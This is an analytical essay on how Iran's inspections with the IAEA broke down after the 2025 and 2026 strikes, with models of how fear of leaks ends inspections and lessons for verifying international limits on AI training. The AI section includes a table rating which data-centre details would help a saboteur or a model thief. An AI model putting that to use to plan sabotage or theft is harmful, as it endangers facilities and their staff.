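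UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025, when six earlier Security Council resolutions came back into force. Britain, France and Germany had started "snapback", a procedure from the 2015 nuclear deal that restores them unless the council votes to keep them lifted. The resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) and heavy water projects, and to let the IAEA check that it has done so. Iran called measures based on snapback "null and void".

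On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement in response. In a letter to Grossi dated the same day, Iran declared the agreement "no longer valid".

Among other requests, the Board asked Grossi to report every quarter on Iran's centrifuges and its uranium, including the uranium's "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". The Board needed this information to judge whether Iran was hiding anything. But the request touched directly on Iran's fear of leaks, because an accurate report would also have shown potential attackers where to strike, and the agency's reports usually reach the press within hours. In practice, the problem did not arise because inspectors could not visit the uranium, so the agency could only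 repeat its estimate from June.

### Which undamaged sites inspectors saw

Cancelling the agreement changed less than Iran's letter suggests, because Iran kept opening undamaged sites to inspectors all winter. News coverage often omits this access. The IAEA's own reports contradict a November 2026 Associated Press report that Bushehr was the only facility the agency had inspected since June 2025.

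| Period | Undamaged sites inspected |
|---|---|
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | None |
| 27 August to 12 November 2025 | Three units at Bushehr; four facilities in Tehran |
| Mid-November 2025 to 29 January 2026 | Four more, which by elimination were the research reactors at Isfahan |
| 14 and 15 February 2026 | A small location in Tehran that holds nuclear material; the waste store at Karaj |
| 28 February to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr only, in June and September |

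The IAEA reported that by 27 February 2026 Iran had given inspectors access at least once to 12 of its 13 undamaged nuclear facilities, but to none of the damaged ones. The remaining undamaged facility, the Karun power plant, was in the early stages of construction and contained no nuclear material.

The AP's statement would be correct if it counted from 28 February 2026, when the second war began. Iran has also been selective. In June 2026 its envoy said Iran had granted access to the sites the war had not affected, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* (2026). That was a fair description of the winter, but by June the agency had gone more than three months without access to, or information about, any declared site except Bushehr. The four Western governments complained, with some justification, that Iran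 had also repeatedly delayed visits before then.

### The war that began on 28 February 2026

In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without more access and information it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and "the continuation of threats" had made normal inspections "materially impracticable". It added that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi wrote back the next day that Iran could not make inspections depend on the removal of threats.

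The agency was also worried about a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. Satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance. On 6 February the agency asked to check the uranium there and to visit the new Isfahan enrichment plant. Iran answered that both places had been attacked.

Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran, on 17 and 26 February, to advise on inspections. Technical talks were due to begin in Vienna the following week, but on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The agency stopped inspections again.

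In early March the IAEA saw on satellite images that the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. Iran also informed the agency of attacks on the Bushehr site on 17, 24 and 27 March and 4 April. One structure about 350 metres from the reactor was damaged. The agency's report of 4 June gave some of the attack dates incorrectly, and the agency corrected them the next day.

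Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June, according to the IAEA. Iran evidently did not keep inspectors out of a site solely because it had been attacked. But Bushehr had no stock of highly enriched uranium to protect, and its location was publicly known.

### The June 2026 resolution

The United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced a new resolution at the Board's June meeting, with 11 other governments as co-sponsors. The Board adopted it on 10 June by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Newsday (2026) reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against it. IranWire reports that Venezuela did not take part and that the United States and Iran had struck each other hours before the vote.

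In the resolution, the Board told Iran to provide complete information on its nuclear material "without delay" and to grant all the access needed to check it. The Board again held back its report to the Security Council. The text published by the IAEA does not mention the attacks. This omission is hard to defend, since the resolution blames Iran for a year without inspections and the bombing was what stopped them. When the four governments introduced the resolution, they referred to Iran's "extenuating circumstances" but said its cooperation still fell far short.

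The unsigned paper opposing the resolution counted at least 17 waves of attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 June 2025 and 4 April 2026. It also argued that before the war Iran had accounted for a fifth of the agency's verification work but only 3% of the world's nuclear facilities, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even ONE gram" of nuclear material. That last argument carries some weight for the years when inspectors were measuring the declared uranium, but very little for the period since June 2025, when they could not have seen a diversion.

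A week after the vote, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. On 24 June, Grossi said inspections would go ahead and the details were being worked out, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But in the following months, the only inspection was another visit to Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September. That month, Iran called it "irrational" to expect normal inspections under continuing attack, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

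### The reward and the November meeting

On 6 November 2026 the US military publicised a reward of up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information on Iran's nuclear programme. AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) reports that the offer covered facilities, equipment and "associated personnel", including scientists. The State Department justified it partly by pointing out that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, so the United States was offering to pay for some of the information that inspectors could no longer collect.

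The US reward offer illustrated Iran's fears clearly. Scientists had died in their homes in June 2025, and Washington was now openly offering money for information about their colleagues. Iran wrote to the IAEA that information on its programme must stay confidential, and the agency promised to protect it. Araghchi also asked the agency and the UN to condemn the reward. The offer is not evidence that the IAEA leaks. If anything, it suggests that Washington was not getting everything it wanted from the agency, though an intelligence service with a good source might still look for more.

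Iran also said, according to the agency's report of 13 November, that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by President Donald Trump, particularly against nuclear facilities. Earlier that month Trump had said he still had to "take care" of one or two targets, including Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Iran reaffirmed that it would return to full inspections once legal and practical conditions allowed.

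The Board met the following week. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

### What the agency can no longer check

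The biggest gap in the IAEA's verification is the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this before the war and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. It has not checked any of the uranium since. At 60% enrichment, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further and built the weapons. Grossi has given the same number.

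The agency aims to detect the diversion of a single bomb's worth of such material within a month. By early December 2026 it had gone more than 17 months without checking. Grossi said in March that most of the uranium was probably still in the Isfahan tunnels, but this was an inference. Containers of uranium gas are small enough to move by truck, and satellite images don't show what a truck is carrying.

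The new enrichment plant at Isfahan makes the gap more serious. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. The visit did not take place, so the agency does not know the plant's exact location, whether it contains nuclear material or whether it works. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If they are right, Iran may have an enrichment plant in the same mountain as most of its uranium enriched to 60%. But the attacks may have wrecked the plant, or Iran may never have installed centrifuges there.

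Iran's refusal to cooperate explains only part of the disruption to inspections. Even a fully cooperative Iran would have had to dig out collapsed tunnels and measure damaged containers, and bombing twice forced the agency to leave. But Iran could have told the agency where the plant was and what had happened to the uranium, and it had not done so by mid-November 2026.

### How Iran's reasons shifted

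| Date | Iranian statement | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Law suspending cooperation | Danger to sites and scientists; no condemnation of the strikes |
| August 2025 | Letter about two inspectors | Mishandling of Fordow documents |
| February 2026 | Letters to the IAEA | Effects of the attacks; threats of new ones |
| June 2026 | Unsigned paper to Board members | Attacks, threats, and bombed sites with no agreed inspection procedures |
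| November 2026 | Letters to the IAEA | Trump's threats; confidentiality after the reward offer |
| 29 November 2026 | Remarks by Mohammad Eslami, head of the AEOI | No condemnation of the strikes |

Iran's fear of leaks was most prominent in 2025. Just before the war, Iran accused Grossi of working with Israel, and that November Eslami claimed that only the IAEA had known where a fuel plant was. In 2026 the fear largely disappeared from Iran's formal case. The June paper makes 11 points, none of which mentions leaked information. Iran may have found it easier to base its case on Trump's threats, which are public, than on leaks, for which it has never produced evidence.

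Iran's warnings of further attacks also became more convincing, whatever its motives for raising them, because the United States and Israel did attack again eight months after the first war. The paper complains that some Western governments had treated the warnings as a pretext.

Leaks and threats are also less separate than the table suggests. If inspectors reported to the Board that they had found 200 kg of uranium in one tunnel, the United States would receive the report as a Board member and could bomb the tunnel without a spy's help. Before the war, an attacker could get the locations of the main plants from many sources. In 2026 the location of the surviving uranium was much more valuable, and inspectors would be among the few outsiders able to confirm it. This is the best argument for Iran's refusal, and it holds even if no one at the IAEA breaks a rule.

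Iran's argument is weaker for the other sites. Iran has given no convincing reason why inspectors cannot visit the Tehran research reactor, which they inspected after the first war and whose location has been public for decades.

The demand for a condemnation is harder to justify on security grounds, since a statement from Vienna would not stop an attack. On the first day of the 2025 war, Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and recalled resolutions in which the agency's member states called armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law. Iran wants the agency to name the attackers and blame them. In Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), Eslami ruled out inspections of threatened or bombed facilities as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes. Rahman reports that Eslami also said Iran had no problem with readmitting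 inspectors everywhere, as before the war, and that the suspension had nothing to do with secrecy. Earlier the same month, Eslami had accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies. If he believed that, a condemnation should not have been enough to let the inspectors back in.

### The Western reply

At the November 2026 Board meeting, the four Western governments said inspectors had long been ready to return and cited Grossi's view that there was "no current technical reason" why they could not reach the bombed sites. His view contradicts the argument that the sites are too dangerous or damaged to enter. Iran is right that there were no agreed procedures for inspecting a bombed enrichment plant, but the agency had been offering to discuss them since the summer of 2025. In February 2026 Grossi wrote that Iran had not replied on whether it would begin those discussions.

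The reply does not address the threats, and it is awkward coming from the United States. An inspector might be able to enter a tunnel safely, but that would not reassure Iran much if American aircraft could destroy the tunnel days later. The other three governments could more credibly urge Iran to admit inspectors, but they could not promise that the United States or Israel would not attack.

In its November report the agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". It had already suggested a modest one in February, proposing that inspectors examine the Isfahan plant's design information at the AEOI's headquarters in Tehran before visiting the plant. Nobody would have had to enter a damaged tunnel for this examination, and under the safeguards agreement Iran could have asked to keep especially sensitive drawings in the country. The inspectors would still have learned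 where the plant was, which Iran may have wanted to avoid.

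## Why suspicion weakens inspections even when it is false

Inspectors cannot check a nuclear plant without learning where it is and what it contains, and an attacker would want the same information. Any country that accepts inspections therefore risks that information reaching an attacker, even if the inspectors follow every rule. Whether the country keeps allowing inspections depends on how large it believes that risk is, so a false belief that information has leaked can end inspections just as a real leak can.

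### Enough monitoring, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating would also show an enemy how to attack. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere they liked.

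In their model, country B might arm, and country A might respond by attacking or by building up its own weapons. They can instead agree that B will not arm and that A will make concessions in return. B can also open itself to monitoring. Let τ be the probability that monitoring catches B in any period in which it cheats. Inspections then have to meet two requirements:

- τ must be at least τ_min, the level at which secretly arming is no longer worth the risk of getting caught.
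- τ must be no higher than τ_max, the level beyond which A learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

If spying alone cannot reach τ_min, an agreement is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max. Suppose A needs a 70% chance of catching B if it cheats, but inspections that catch cheating more than 50% of the time would make an attack on B worthwhile. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both.

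The upper limit is the largest τ that satisfies this inequality:

1 + δW_A(τ) − k + δ[λW_B + (1 − λ)V_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is everything the two countries can share over time if they keep the peace. They divide one unit in each period, and δ is how much they value the next period compared with this one. W_A(τ) is what A can expect from a conflict after learning what inspections at level τ reveal. The other terms cover the current period's unit and what B can expect if it shuts out the inspectors and tries to arm. Arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and B can expect W_B if it succeeds and V_B if it fails. If the two countries' options for breaking the agreement are together worth more than the peace, no division of the benefits will keep both countries in the agreement.

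For example, suppose δ is 0.9, so there are 10 units to share. Arming lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 30% of the time, and B can expect 8 units if it succeeds and 2 if it fails. The inequality holds only while W_A is below about 6.3. If A could already expect 6 units from attacking without inspections, even slightly useful information from inspectors would make an agreement impossible.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because B would open up until A was satisfied. The trade-off is worst when the banned activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. Enrichment plants are large and few, while a country could turn uranium into a weapon at many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the JCPOA provided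 for thorough monitoring of Iran's centrifuge plants but not of its military bases.

The model assumes that both countries know how much inspections would help an attacker, but in reality B has to guess. If it wrongly believes that inspectors pass everything to A, it will set τ_max too low and refuse inspections that would have been safe.

### Evidence from Iraq and earlier arms talks

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing partly on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, argue that he was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the office that hid Iraq's weapons work also ran his personal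 security, so inspectors could not investigate that work without learning how he was protected. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, a mistake that contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Saddam had good reason to be afraid. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes January 1999 press reports that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about his security services, and that this helped it choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed eavesdropping equipment at UNSCOM's request. The Washington Post reported that the administration gave UNSCOM the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest. This is the closest precedent for what Iran alleges, though it involved UNSCOM rather than the IAEA.

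Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because they would have revealed how weak it was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without official access.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, using a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

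Much of this evidence comes from private records, where officials had little reason to fake a fear to influence the enemy. However, the fear was largely justified in Iraq and Britain, so these cases show that the trade-off is real but not what effect a mistaken fear has.

### Why an inspectorate has to be trusted with secrets

A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by telling A only whether B is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate. B may suspect that A has spies inside it, as the United States reportedly had in UNSCOM.

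Governments that give intelligence to an inspectorate also need to trust it. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma". A government that has discovered a secret nuclear plant wants to expose it, but publishing the evidence might reveal a spy or show other countries what its satellites can see. An international organisation can help by acting as what they call a "bank vault", which receives the details in confidence, checks them against other information, and publishes only its conclusions. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2020 chapter on the IAEA, Carnegie and Carson found that better protection of intelligence led governments to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

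In Carnegie and Carson's interviews, officials at international organisations said leaks of sensitive information were rare. Insiders have a reason to say this, and they can't count thefts that nobody noticed. One official admitted that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, but he thought the protection was still worthwhile because it kept everyone else out. Such protection may satisfy a government that wants to hide its sources from most of the world, but it would not reassure Iran, which is worried about those few governments.

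The IAEA also risks losing Iran's trust when it accepts intelligence from Iran's enemies. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that inspectors need this help because spy agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret work, while inspectors can enter a site and check. Acton notes that such sharing is controversial and seemed to have become more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

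Relying on other governments' staff creates a similar problem. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that after the UNSCOM scandal, a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. This may be difficult in Iran. Defense One (2026) reported that experts think the IAEA could make inspections there work again only if American nuclear security specialists took part.

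### How one attack can change the decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A country gains 10 units from accepting inspections, perhaps through sanctions relief. It would lose 200 if inspection data enabled an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If p is the chance of such an attack, the country should accept inspections as long as

10 − 200p > 0, or p < 5%

Suppose its government thinks there is a 20% chance that the inspectorate leaks. It puts the chance of an attack in a given year at 60% if there is a leak and, because its enemies have other sources, 40% if there is not. A leak would therefore add 20 percentage points to the risk of attack. So p is 20% times 20%, or 4%, and the country accepts inspections.

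Then somebody attacks one of its plants. By Bayes' rule, the government should now put the chance that the inspectorate leaks at

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

The new value of p is about 5.5%, so the country refuses further inspections, even though its government still thinks the inspectorate is probably honest. The government has not reasoned badly, and the inspectorate may have done nothing wrong.

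| What has happened | Belief that the inspectorate leaks | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 4.0% | Accept |
| One attack | 27% | 5.5% | Refuse |
| Attacks in two years running | 36% | 7.2% | Refuse |
| One year without an attack | 14% | 2.9% | Accept |

In the third row, the second attack counts as fresh evidence. If the attackers used the same source both times, such as a spy inside the plant, the second attack should change the belief less.

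Years without an attack are also evidence about whether the inspectorate is leaking. If it is honest, the country should expect no attack in 60% of years, and a government that took those years into account would slowly come to trust it. But security officials investigate only when something explodes, and if they count only the attacks, they will eventually become convinced that there is a leak, whether or not there is one.

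### Why a denial changes so little

A denial should reduce suspicion only if a leaking inspectorate would be less likely than an honest one to issue it. Both would deny the charge, so the government's suspicion stays at 27%.

The head of an inspection agency can sincerely deny spying and still be wrong. In January 1999 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, answered the first spying reports with "Are we spies? Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Two months later, Springer writes, The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that transmitted images from UNSCOM's cameras, and that the antennas picked up Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Butler denied knowing about the operation. If the report was accurate, he may have been telling the truth about what he knew even though Iraq was right about the spying.

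An inspectorate can prove that it did not leak information only by ruling out every way the information could have escaped. Its computer logs can show who opened a file, but not what an employee remembered and told someone, and a skilled hacker might leave no trace. The IAEA also could not let Iranian investigators search its files freely without exposing other countries' secrets. The attackers know where they got their information, but they have good reason to keep quiet, and Iran would have little reason to believe them. The agency's best defence is that it never had the information, as with the recordings that stayed under seal in Iran.

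An inspectorate can do somewhat better by taking a step that a leaking one would avoid. Suppose an honest inspectorate would let outside auditors examine its security 90% of the time, and a leaking one only 30% of the time. If the inspectorate admits the auditors, the government's belief that it leaks should fall from 27% to about 11%, and the country would accept inspections again. But this would not work if foreign spies had penetrated the inspectorate without its knowledge, because it would admit the auditors as readily as one without spies, and the auditors would have to find the spies themselves.

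### Telling fear from pretext

A country hiding a weapons programme benefits from making the same accusation. The accusation is easy to make, the inspectorate can rarely disprove it, and it gives other governments a respectable reason to tolerate the country's refusal to cooperate. Carnegie and Carson describe a similar problem in a trade dispute over shipbuilding. South Korea refused to hand over details of its firms' costs, saying this would help their competitors, and the European Union could not tell whether it was protecting business secrets or hiding evidence against itself.

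American officials mistook Saddam's fear for guilt, which led to a war. But if they attribute a guilty country's behavior to fear, they might give it time to build a bomb.

A proposal for safer forms of access is one useful sign of a country's motives. A frightened government with nothing to hide should want inspectors to confirm that, as long as they learn little else. It might ask them to read drawings on its own territory, delay the release of recordings, or let it examine a sample of their equipment, as Iran did in the Karaj settlement. A government with something to hide could also make such an offer, so it matters whether the proposed access would catch cheating. The American missile sensor was a good solution because it protected secrets and could still recognise a banned missile.

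The limits should also match the suspected source of the leak. A government that suspects the cameras should want to restrict or examine them, and one that worries about published reports should ask for rounded figures or later publication. Removing experienced inspectors would solve neither problem. This test does not always separate the two motives, though. Iran's refusal to show inspectors its surviving uranium is a sensible precaution if Iran fears another bombing, but a country that was diverting the uranium would also refuse.

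Finally, outsiders can watch whether the limits end once the concern has been addressed. Iran's conditions for full cooperation go beyond safety. According to Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), it reportedly also wanted to continue enrichment and avoid the return of UN sanctions. Its reasons have also shifted since the June 2025 strikes. But nobody has guaranteed that the attacks are over, and the IAEA cannot. War on the Rocks' *Consequences Unfold* (2025) argued that only negotiations with the Trump administration could produce credible commitments. Until Iran has such a commitment, its refusal to cooperate fully does not prove that the fear is a pretext.

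A government can also have both motives, as Saddam's did when it used one office to hide weapons work and to keep him alive. In that case, removing the threat would restore some access but probably not all of it.

### Inspections that survived the charge

Inspections can continue for years despite accusations of spying, if the country gains enough from them. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, writes that the agency had routine access to Iran's enrichment programme for 23 years and carried out hundreds of inspections a year. For much of that time, Iranian officials accused it of helping assassins and saboteurs. They still accepted the JCPOA in 2015 because it promised relief from sanctions.

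In the example with invented numbers, if the gain from inspections rises from 10 to 30, the country can tolerate a p of up to 15%. It would then keep accepting inspections until it thought the inspectorate was 75% likely to be leaking. If the gain falls back to 10, a much weaker suspicion is enough to end them. This fits Iran's behaviour reasonably well, since it made its broad cuts to inspections after the United States had left the JCPOA in 2018 and restored sanctions.

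Iraq is a more mixed case. RFE/RL noted that inspectors worked there for eight years although Saddam had long accused some of them of being spies. But Iraq refused to accept long-term monitoring until November 1993, partly because it associated inspectors with continued sanctions, according to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring that October. Even while inspectors were working, Iraq obstructed them mostly at the places that mattered most to both sides, the palaces and security offices where Saddam felt most vulnerable.

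## What Iran's experience means for inspecting AI development

Several research groups have proposed international limits on the most powerful AI systems, enforced by inspections, but governments have not agreed to a treaty. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University expects that one would probably combine features of existing inspection systems, including the IAEA's. It would then raise the same problem as Iran's charges, because what an inspector learns about a data centre could also help somebody attack it or steal from it.

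### What the proposals would inspect

Developers train an AI model by running a huge number of calculations on specialised chips. The calculations gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anybody who copies the finished weights can run the model. Inspectors cannot yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is, so Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in for danger. Chips are also easier to find and count than ideas or software.

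The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop governments and companies from building AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor training above 10²². Anyone whose chips have more total computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Every 90 days, each government would update a register of these chips' locations, types, numbers and connections. The coalition could also use resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues accept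 that there is no political will for such a treaty yet.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework the IAEA uses to AI. They describe six ways to check what chips are doing: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They warn that inspections could expose sensitive information, and they count any unauthorised access as a leak, even if the public never hears of it. They are mainly concerned about theft of models, data and code, but they also note that knowing where the chips are could help governments enforce the rules, possibly by force.

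Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also cite the IAEA, and they use Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors to illustrate the conflict between openness and security. Their proposed solution is to check the computing without showing it to the other side:

1. Hardware in the data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and software in use. The code does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if somebody changed the data later.
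2. The operator sends the full data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier codes and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Harack and colleagues think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They list designing a secure neutral centre among the unsolved problems.

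*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access the inspected country has to give. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one at a time. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines the goal of verification as checking claims about AI without compromising a system's security or its owner's secrets. That definition covers theft better than bombing, because a bomber can do a lot of damage without learning anything about the model.

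### Inspections where rivals expect sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to sabotage each other's AI projects. They argue that a country that got far ahead could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Either prospect would give rivals a reason to act first, by hacking a training run to degrade it or bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that fear of sabotage would restrain all sides, much as fear of retaliation has restrained countries with nuclear weapons, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent to rivals.

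Iran's behaviour suggests that transparency would be hard to maintain if governments expected attacks on their data centres. Iran put an enrichment plant inside a mountain, stopped giving early notice of new plants, and kept inspectors away from its most valuable uranium after the bombing. Those governments would have similar reasons to bury or hide their data centres.

Barnett and Scher (2025) make a related criticism in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, that mutual sabotage restrains rivals only if they can see into and disrupt each other's projects. Security must therefore be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to get in. Barnett and Scher think both conditions are hard to predict and could disappear if training no longer needed thousands of advanced chips.

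MIRI's draft treaty would itself permit sabotage. Given credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, other members could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. Force is supposed to be a last resort, must be proportionate, and must end when the threat does.

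A separate article would protect secrets, but it also requires the coalition's technical staff to give the United States and China everything they receive. The staff may not "filter or withhold information" from either government because, Scher and colleagues explain, both would insist on doing their own analysis. Iran accuses the IAEA of secretly passing its information to the governments that attack it. Under this draft, the inspectorate would openly share countries' information with the United States and China, so a smaller country could reasonably fear that the chip register would be used to choose targets.

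Under the MIRI draft, an inspector's report could also supply the evidence that makes an attack permissible. Iranian officials called the Board's 2025 finding of non-compliance a pretext for war, although that finding did not authorise force. The draft would therefore give governments more reason to obstruct inspectors and to pressure the people who write the reports.

Scher and colleagues also overstate how well the IAEA's rules protect information when they write that its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Some national laws may impose such penalties, but the negotiators of the Additional Protocol did not adopt Germany's proposal to require every member state to do so.

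### What an inspector would learn at one data centre

Suppose a company has 10,000 H100 chips and has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume a realistic speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. If the company used all its chips, it would reach the limit in

10²⁴ / (10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

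An inspector who counted the chips once a month would learn almost nothing about compliance. She needs to know what the chips did between visits. One way is to keep accounts, as the IAEA does for uranium:

unaccounted computing = what the chips could have done − what the declared jobs used

In 30 days these chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 26 times the limit. If the inspector's estimate of their activity were off by 4%, a forbidden training run could go undetected. Baker and colleagues warn that small jobs could fall within the margin of error of power sensors. The inspector would probably also need records of individual jobs.

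The table shows which information she needs and how useful it would be to someone who wanted to wreck the data centre or steal a model's weights. The ratings are judgements.

| Information | Needed to check the limit? | Value to a saboteur | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Low | Low |
| Location | Yes, for visits | High if the site is small or hidden | Some |
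| Total power use over time | Yes, as a cross-check | Some; it shows when a large job is running | Low |
| Layout of the power supply and cooling | Mostly no | High | Low |
| Speed of the links between chips | Yes; training usually needs fast links | Low | Low |
| Full network design | In part, to rule out hidden connections | High | High |
| Staff names | Only for interviews | High | High |
| Operations used by each job | Yes | Some | Low |
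| Full logs, code and training data | For spot checks | Some | High |
| Model weights | For some spot checks | Low | The thing the thief wants |

Inspectors don't need much of the most dangerous information. A drawing of a data center's transformers and cooling pumps would help a saboteur, since the explosion at Natanz in April 2021 stopped the centrifuges by cutting their power. An inspector mainly needs the reading on the power meter. She also has to make sure that no cable bypasses the meter, but she can check this in the building and leave the drawings there, as Iran's safeguards agreement allows for sensitive designs.

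Harack and colleagues think an inspector on such a visit, using only her own senses, would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive, because she would see only the building's layout, the equipment and how it is connected. That is a fair judgement about the risk of model theft but too optimistic about the risk of sabotage, because the layout is part of what a saboteur wants to know.

The job records are harder to protect. The company could train a forbidden model for 28 hours and claim that the chips had spent the time answering customers' questions. To catch this, the inspector could pick a few minutes of the declared work at random, have it run again and check whether the results match. The MIRI draft includes such reruns. But a rerun may need the company's code, customer data and weights, so there is good reason to do it in a neutral data centre that reports only "pass" or "fail".

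A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, while a model with a trillion weights stored at eight bits each contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model this way. But a single answer could still reveal a secret, such as whether the company had used military data, if an inspector could choose her questions without supervision. Both sides would therefore have to approve the type of test in advance, and only the choice of which minutes to check should stay secret.

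### Researchers' names

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics. The coalition could also track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The group is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced models.

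Hiding these people's names would not protect them much. OpenAI listed 470 contributors when it announced GPT-5, and the paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 names 199 authors. Iran's experience also supports this, since the public lists that Iran blamed did not name the scientists killed between 2010 and 2012. An attacker would learn more from an up-to-date database of who works where and on what, or from interview notes that reveal which researcher understands a crucial technique.

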